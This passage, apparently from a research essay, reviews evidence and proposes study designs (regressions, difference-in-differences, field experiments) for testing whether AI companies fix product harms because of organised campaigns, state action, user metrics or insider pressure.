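Boycott studies start with people who have already organised. To separate the effect of organisation from the effect of harm, researchers also need to include people who never protested. The economist James Hamilton did this in *Testing for Environmental Racism* (1995), a study of where American hazardous-waste companies planned to expand their plants between 1987 and 1992.

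Hamilton tested three explanations. The companies might have been prejudiced, they might have chosen places where residents would accept less compensation, or they might have avoided places where residents were likely to organise against them. He used voter turnout as a sign of how likely residents were to act together. Neighbourhoods that the companies chose for expansion were on average 25% non-white, compared with 18% for the others. But when he considered all three explanations together, the likelihood of collective action best explained the companies' choices.

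This is some of the strongest evidence that organisation matters, because it includes communities that stayed silent. It also shows that a group can influence a company without campaigning, if the company expects trouble from it. But turnout is an imperfect measure, since people who vote may also have better lawyers or know more politicians.

The result may carry over to AI companies' decisions about particular places, such as where to build a data centre. It applies less well to a chatbot, which a company usually releases in many countries at once. The people a chatbot harms rarely all live in one neighbourhood, so the company can't easily estimate how likely they are to organise.

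Medical research allows a more direct comparison between advocacy and harm, because researchers can count how many people each disease kills. In *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding* (2012), the sociologist Rachel Kahn Best tracked American government funding for 53 diseases over 19 years and found that advocacy increased a disease's funding. Patients whose disease had less advocacy could therefore lose out on research funding even if it killed just as many people.

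But the advocates also changed how politicians compared diseases. They publicised how much the government spent on each disease per death, to argue that their own disease deserved more. Anybody can then use those figures to point out a deadly disease that has few advocates. A published count of serious harms from each AI product could also help people who have no campaign.

Best's study is about a government, whereas an AI company does not even have to publish its safety budget. Also, promising treatments may attract both advocates and funding to a disease, which would make advocacy look more powerful than it is.

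Airlines offer a closer parallel to a company that deals with individual complaints. *When Social Media Delivers Customer Service* (2018), by Priyanga Gunarathne, Huaxia Rui and Abraham Seidmann, analysed complaints that passengers sent to major American airlines on Twitter. The airlines were more likely to answer customers with more followers, and answered them faster. They were less likely to answer a complaint that also mentioned other companies, perhaps because each company left the reply to another.

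This finding supports the view that companies respond to publicity, because a person's follower count measures their audience, not how organised they are. The same probably applies to AI companies' public accounts, where staff can also see who is complaining. But whether a company replies doesn't show whether it will concede anything. An airline might answer a celebrity within minutes and refuse the refund, or ignore an unknown passenger on Twitter and pay the claim by email.

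### What do press reports leave out?

Most of these studies depend on what journalists choose to report, which can distort a comparison between organised and unorganised groups. Suppose a company receives 100 complaints from organised groups and 100 from unorganised people, and fixes the problem in 20 of each. Newspapers report all the organised complaints but only 20 of the others, two of which led to a fix. A researcher who relied on newspapers would find a concession rate of 20% for organised groups and 10% for unorganised people, although the company had treated them alike.

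Harms that nobody notices have the opposite effect. Suppose the company's product also caused 300 harms that the people affected never discovered and the company never fixed. The company would then have fixed 20 out of 400 problems for unorganised people, or 5%. Newspaper coverage would make it look twice as responsive to these people as it was.

Both kinds of omission are likely with AI. A developer can retrain a model to stop a harmful behaviour without telling anyone, and a large business customer can win a change in a private meeting. Johnson and colleagues suspect that shareholder pressure and financial forecasts also lead organisations to abandon algorithms, but public sources seldom reveal either. A rejected applicant may never find out that a model misjudged her. Cases outside the English-speaking world are especially easy to miss, and Johnson and colleagues acknowledge searching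 only in English.

King accepts that newspapers miss many boycotts, but argues that a boycott without coverage has little chance of disrupting a company. He also expects the omission to make his estimates of the sponsor's influence too low. Relying on newspapers is reasonable in a study of what gives a boycott more coverage, but it is a bigger problem for a comparison with diffuse groups, whom newspapers are most likely to miss.

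Some studies avoid the problem by starting from a list that doesn't depend on the news. Hamilton used companies' plans for their plants, and Best used a set of diseases. Raji and Buolamwini's facial-analysis audit tested the products themselves. The table compares this section's studies of many cases.

| Study | Sample and comparison | Main result | Main weakness | Relevance to AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
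| Xiao and colleagues | 1,060 AI incidents; counts of each response | Outcry in 95 and design changes in 112 | No figure for how many incidents had both | Direct, but can't show whether outcry works |
| Chappidi and Singh | 91 abandoned AI systems and 17 survey cases; public and internal reasons | Ethics dominates public cases; technical problems dominate the survey | No comparison with systems that stayed in use; tiny survey | Moderate; many survey cases were prototypes |
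| Johnson and colleagues | 40 disputed algorithms; 24 abandoned and 16 still in use | Consumer products fell faster, and publicity helped | Hand-picked, well-documented cases; no statistical test | Moderate; mostly older systems |
| King on concessions | US boycotts, 1990–2005; more and less media attention | More coverage, more concessions, especially after a decline in reputation | Only boycotts that newspapers reported | Moderate; the link with reputation should carry over |
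| King on coverage | 133 US boycotts; formal and informal sponsors | Large organisations got over 10 times the rate of further coverage | Measures coverage and share prices, not concessions | Limited; social media has since made attention easier to get |
| Kellogg Insight on gradual reform | 300 US companies, 1993–2009; more and less frequent targets | 22% of boycotts won a concession; frequent targets adopted more committees and reports | Such reforms were spreading anyway | Moderate; safety teams may work in a similar way |
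| Hamilton | Hazardous-waste plants' plans, 1987–92; places chosen and not chosen | Companies avoided places likely to organise | Voter turnout is an indirect measure | Good for local decisions, weak for chatbots |
| Best | 53 diseases over 19 years; more and less advocacy | Advocacy brought more research money | Promising science may attract both | Limited; governments answer to voters |
| Gunarathne and colleagues | Complaints to US airlines on Twitter; customers with more and fewer followers | More followers, more and faster replies | Measures replies, not remedies | Good for public replies, weak for product changes |

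## What research could tell the explanations apart?

To find out why companies concede, a researcher needs a list of harms that doesn't depend on protests or news reports. The repository that Xiao and colleagues used depends on news reports. Testing the products directly would produce a better list. For example, a researcher could run the same 50 safety tests on ten chatbots and follow each failure for a year to see who complained and what the company did. Tests miss some harms, such as a teenager's growing dependence on a companion app, so the list should also draw on public surveys and reports from clinics.

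### What should the dataset record?

| Measure | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Severity | Experts rate the typical harm to one person from 1 to 5, without knowing whether anyone campaigned |
| Number affected | An estimate of how many people the fault harmed, with a range |
| Organisation | Whether a campaign, union, advocacy group or coordinated lawsuit was acting on this harm, and from what date |
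| State action | The date of the first official letter, inquiry, lawsuit or new law, and the penalty available |
| Revenue at risk | The share of the company's revenue that comes from customers who might leave over the harm |
| Cost of the fix | Engineering time and lost sales, as estimated by engineers outside the company |
| Response | The highest step reached on the scale from silence to binding rule, and whether the fault was gone when researchers retested the product |

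The experts need to rate severity without knowing which harms drew campaigns, because a famous campaign can make a harm seem worse than it is. Researchers also need to record dates, because a campaign that began after a regulator's first letter can't have prompted it.

A regression then estimates how much each measure matters when the others stay the same. In the simplest version, the response is 1 if the company made a substantive change within a year and 0 if it didn't:

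response = a + b₁(organised) + b₂(severity) + b₃(log number) + b₄(state action) + b₅(revenue at risk) + b₆(cost of fix) + e

- a is the starting point, the predicted chance of a concession when every other measure is zero.
- b₁ is the difference between organised and unorganised episodes that are alike in every other measure. A value of 0.12 means that organised groups won a concession 12 percentage points more often.
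- b₂ is the change for each extra point of severity.
- b₃ is the change for each tenfold increase in the number of people affected. The logarithm is there because 900 extra victims probably matter more to a company that had 100 than to one that had a million.
- b₄ is the difference that state action makes.
- b₅ is the change for each extra 1% of revenue at risk.
- b₆ is the change for each extra $1m that the fix costs, and should be negative.
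- e is everything the dataset leaves out, such as a chief executive's convictions.

Insider leverage has no term of its own, because outsiders seldom know when staff have objected. Studying it requires companies' internal records.

### How can a correct calculation mislead?

Suppose the dataset has 40 episodes, and that people organised in half of them. These numbers are invented.

| Episodes | Organised: companies conceded | Unorganised: companies conceded | Gap |
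|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 12 of 20 (60%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 35 points |
| With state action | 10 of 12 (83%) | 4 of 5 (80%) | 3 points |
| Without state action | 2 of 8 (25%) | 1 of 15 (7%) | 18 points |

Organised groups' seemingly large advantage shrinks when we separate the episodes by state action, to 3 points where the state acted and 18 where it didn't, or about 12 on average. This is because the state acted in 12 of the organised episodes and only five of the others, and companies usually conceded when it did.

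Whether 35 or 12 points is the better estimate of the campaigners' effect depends on why the state acted, which the table cannot show. Regulators may have opened their inquiries first, and campaigners may have joined in because they thought they could win. In that case, the 35-point gap includes the regulators' effect, and 12 is closer to the truth. But the campaigners may instead have persuaded the regulators to act. A company that gave in to a regulator was then also giving in to the campaign indirectly, and adjusting for state action would remove about 23 points that were due to the campaigners.

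This is why the textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) warns that adjusting for anything that happens after the supposed cause is "almost always a bad idea".

If campaigns do prompt state action, the 12 points don't reliably measure what organisation achieves without the state either. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) illustrates the problem with a medical example. A good treatment keeps some very weak patients alive, so comparing only survivors can make the treatment look harmful. The invented dataset could have a similar problem. When regulators act without a campaign, they probably have another reason, such as a child's death. The five unorganised episodes with state action may therefore involve unusually severe harms, which companies might have fixed anyway. Comparing them with 12 milder harms that reached a regulator through a campaign would make organisation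 look useless.

Adjusting for severity would help, but other factors can also influence both the regulator and the company. *Testing identification in mediation and dynamic treatment models* (2024) suggests measuring such factors shortly before the intermediate step, here the regulator's decision to act. Press coverage is especially hard to adjust for, because a campaign can create coverage that then sways the regulator and the company separately. *Post-Treatment Confounding in Causal Mediation Studies* (2021) proposes a sensitivity analysis for this kind of problem, which recalculates the result under different assumptions about what researchers can't observe.

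Forty episodes are also too few. If one more of the five unorganised groups with state action had won a concession, organised groups' 3-point lead would have become a 17-point deficit, and if one fewer had won, the lead would have grown to 23 points.

### Comparing places before and after a law

Difference-in-differences compares how much a product changes in a place with a new law and in a place without one. Suppose an image generator undresses people in 60% of test requests from Texas before a law takes effect and 20% afterwards, a fall of 40 points. Over the same months, its rate in a state without the law falls from 60% to 45%. The 15-point fall there presumably has another cause, such as bad publicity, so the estimated effect of the law is the remaining 25 points.

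This comparison works only if the two states would have changed by the same amount without the law. Researchers can't observe that directly, but they can check whether the two rates moved together in the months before the law takes effect. So they need to start testing well before then, from internet addresses in both states. They can use photographs of themselves, as the Reuters reporters who tested Grok did.

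Differences between American state laws on fake nudes could help test whether companies respond to the law. According to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), California and New York regulate the services that distribute the images, while Tennessee, Arkansas and Texas try to regulate the tools that create them. If companies are responding to these laws, image generators should change more in Texas, and websites should remove images faster in New York. If both kinds of company change equally in both states, the laws are probably not the reason.

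Researchers should measure what the product does and treat enforcement as a separate event, because the date of a law doesn't show whether companies obey it. Stanford University (2026) reported that only 9% of registered data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, fully follow a Californian privacy law passed in 2023.

A bigger problem is that a company may respond to one state's law by changing its product everywhere. Texas and the comparison state would then improve together, and the method would show no effect even though the law caused the whole change. Comparing companies that operate in Texas with companies that don't would help, but nearly all the large developers operate everywhere.

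The new law might also lead victims in Texas to organise. Researchers would want to adjust for how organised victims are, but *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"* (2026) shows that when the law changes a variable like this, the result can be biased whether they adjust for it or not.

### Dating the company's decisions

A company's own records would show when somebody proposed a safeguard, when engineers started work, and when managers approved it. If a plan from July scheduled parental controls for December and the company released them in September, later outside pressure may have brought the release forward by three months, but it can't be why the company decided to build them. Researchers could use these records to test OpenAI's claim that it was already building tools for families before the Raines sued.

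Researchers also need to know about products the company decided not to build, since outsiders have no product to test when a company prevents harm this way. Chappidi and Singh call this non-development, and distinguish it from abandoning an existing system. Several of the possible reasons they list for both are unrelated to safety, such as weak support from senior managers, a lack of client interest, and a cheaper product from another supplier. A company might later describe a decision made for any of these reasons as responsible restraint.

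Companies could choose flattering documents to release after a campaign or lawsuit. To prevent this, the embedded evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit could store a sealed copy of each company's safety plans every month, before anyone knew which campaigns or lawsuits were coming. Researchers could later open the copies and see what had changed. Managers might still write the plans with future readers in mind.

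Even when the dates are accurate, a safeguard may follow a protest by coincidence. If a company approves two safeguards a month at random times, there is more than a one-in-three chance that it approves at least one in the week after any given protest. Researchers should therefore compare many weeks with and without pressure rather than rely on a single sequence.

### Tracing one decision through court documents

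Process tracing examines a single decision in detail. The researcher lists the evidence they would expect if each explanation were true, then looks for it in emails, minutes and testimony.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a company added a safeguard because of an upcoming Senate hearing. If the hearing was the reason, there might be a 40% chance of finding an email in which a manager tells staff to finish before it. If it wasn't, the chance might be 5%. Finding such an email would raise the researcher's estimate from 50% to 89%. Searching and finding nothing would lower it only to 39%, because managers often don't write their reasons down. The 40% and 5% are judgements, so the researcher should publish them before opening the files.

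Lawsuits are the main way outsiders get such documents from AI companies. The internal Meta messages that New Mexico obtained are one example, and the cases against OpenAI may produce more. Researchers would need all the messages around a decision, since each side in a lawsuit quotes the ones that help it. Some gaps would remain, because companies can usually keep their lawyers' advice secret and a settlement may keep other documents from becoming public.

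Court documents also come only from companies that have been sued. Because a court was involved in every case, a collection of these documents would probably make state pressure look more important than it is across the industry.

### Reporting the same fault in different ways

In a field experiment, researchers send real organisations requests that differ in only one respect, and choose at random who gets which version. Severe harms attract more organised groups, which makes it hard to separate the effect of pressure from the effect of severity. Random assignment solves this problem because the researchers decide which requests come with pressure.

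Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, did this with 2,103 Chinese county governments. Each received an online message from a fictitious unemployed man who wanted help getting a welfare payment. In some messages, he added that he and others in the same position would work out what they could do together. In others, he threatened to report the problem to higher officials, and in a third set he mentioned his long membership of the Communist Party.

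| Message | Counties that replied |
|---|---|
| Plain request | 32% |
| Hint of collective action | 42% |
| Threat to tell higher officials | 40% |
| Party membership | 36% |

The two threats resemble organised pressure and state pressure, and they worked about equally well. The difference between mentioning party membership and making the plain request could be due to chance. Hinting at collective action also made counties about 10 percentage points more likely to reply publicly, from a base of 21%. But the study looked at governments rather than AI developers, and it measured whether they replied, not whether anyone received the payment.

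*Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study of the social media platform X, comes closer to AI safety. The researchers used AI to generate nude images of five women who don't exist and posted each image ten times. They reported 25 of the posts as copyright violations, which American law requires platforms to deal with promptly. They reported the other 25 as non-consensual nudity, which X's policy banned but no federal law then required it to remove. X removed all 25 posts reported for copyright within 25 hours and none of the others within three weeks.

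The comparison was imperfect because the copyright reports were longer and the researchers sent them a week later. X also removed all copies of each woman's picture within minutes of each other, so the 25 removals may reflect only about five decisions. The study varied the legal basis of the complaint but not the type of complainant, since each report appeared to come from one woman acting alone.

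Repeating the study could test the effect of a new law. Since 19 May 2026, American platforms have had to provide a way to get non-consensual nude images removed within 48 hours of a valid report, with penalties of up to $53,088 per violation (Hindi, 2026, *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*). Reports of nudity should now work much better, while copyright reports, which the law doesn't cover, should work as before. But the Grok scandal happened between the original study and the new law and might have changed X's behaviour by itself, so results from early May 2026 would be a better baseline than results from 2024.

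Nobody has yet run the experiment that would best test whether AI companies favour organised groups. Researchers would collect several hundred real safety faults and randomly assign each report to one of three types of sender: an ordinary user, an established advocacy group, or a user who copies in a regulator. They would then retest the product after 30 and 90 days. If companies fixed 25% of the faults reported by ordinary users, the researchers would need about 150 faults per type of sender for an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 40% for another type.

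Each report would have to concern a different fault, because fixing a fault for one person fixes it for everyone. The researchers would also have to count unanswered reports. *Effects conditional on post-treatment events generated by independent mechanisms* (2026) points out that even a randomised study can go wrong if it analyses people according to something that happened after the treatment. If advocacy groups get replies to minor complaints and ordinary users get them only for alarming ones, comparing only the answered reports would be unfair to the advocacy groups.

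### What are the ethical limits?

In 2021 a team led by Jonathan Mayer, a computer scientist at Princeton University, emailed websites with questions about privacy law. Some of the emails were written to look like enquiries from ordinary users, and MediaPost's *Princeton Apologizes For Controversial 'Secret Shopper' Privacy Study* reports that they didn't mention Princeton or any research. Some recipients thought they were about to be sued. Mayer apologised, stopped the study and deleted all the replies.

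Princeton's ethics board had decided that the study did not involve human subjects, because it was about websites' policies. The board that considered the X study reached a similar conclusion. In both cases, people might have had to read and deal with the messages, so a board's clearance does not prove that a study is harmless. Chen and colleagues had their boards' approval to deceive officials. They never told the officials about the experiment, partly to save the officials' time and partly to avoid making them suspicious of real applicants.

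Deceiving an AI company's safety staff could do more damage, because a false report about a suicidal teenager might delay help for a real one. Researchers can avoid most of the deception by recruiting real people and groups who agree to report real faults. They should leave any fault that could get somebody killed out of the experiment and report it at once by the fastest route. They should also set a date after which they report every remaining fault through every channel. Under these rules, the experiment would show little about how companies respond to the gravest harms.

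Experiments can also distort other people's data. OECD's *X (Twitter) Fails to Remove AI-Generated Deepfake Nudes Reported as Nonconsensual Content* (2024) records an AI incident in which harm occurred, based on news reports about the X study, although the women in the pictures were fictional. A researcher building a dataset from such records would have to remove entries like this one.

### What problems would remain?

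Some companies fix a fault because they expect a campaign, and the dataset would wrongly count this as a concession to an unorganised group. Suppose three of the five unorganised concessions in the invented example were like this. Without the prospect of a campaign, companies would have conceded in only two of the 20 unorganised episodes, and the gap would have been 50 points instead of 35. Researchers could reduce this error by recording whether a capable group already existed when the harm came to light, even if it never campaigned. Hamilton used voter turnout similarly in his study of hazardous waste.

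Outside an experiment, researchers would still have to separate organisation from severity. They could look for something that makes organising easier but has no other connection with the harm. For instance, a law centre that specialises in chatbot cases might open in one state and not in another. If companies then responded faster to similar harms in the state with the centre, organisation would be a likely reason. But the centre may have opened in that state because lawsuits are easy to win there, so the companies could be responding to the state's law.

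Companies also copy each other. If a campaign persuades one developer to add a safeguard and four competitors follow, the dataset will show five concessions, four of them without a campaign. Researchers should record whether a competitor had already made the same change, and analyse the first company to make each change separately from those that followed.

The small number of frontier developers limits what any of these methods can prove. If campaigners choose three of six companies at random, there are 20 possible sets of three, so the targets would all improve more than the other three by chance one time in 20. In Raji and Buolamwini's facial-analysis audit, there was a one-in-ten chance that the three named companies would all do better than the other two even if naming them made no difference. Studying many faults at each company helps, but 100 decisions by one management team are less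 informative than 100 decisions by different companies.

### What would count against each explanation?

| Explanation | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Organised pressure | In the experiment with real faults, companies fix those reported by advocacy groups no more often and no sooner than those reported by ordinary users |
| State pressure | Companies that a new law covers improve no more than similar companies outside its reach |
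| User metrics | Internal records show companies repeatedly approving safeguards that their own tests predicted would drive users away |
| Insider leverage | Dated plans show that managers had usually approved the changes before staff objected |
| Severity weighed against the cost of a fix | A company fixes one fault and leaves another that is equally harmful and equally cheap to fix |

The X study already provides a finding of the last kind. The pictures in both groups were the same and equally easy for X to delete, yet it removed only the ones with a copyright claim. X may have found the copyright reports more credible because they included a link to the original picture and a legal declaration. But that would hardly explain why it removed none of the other 25.
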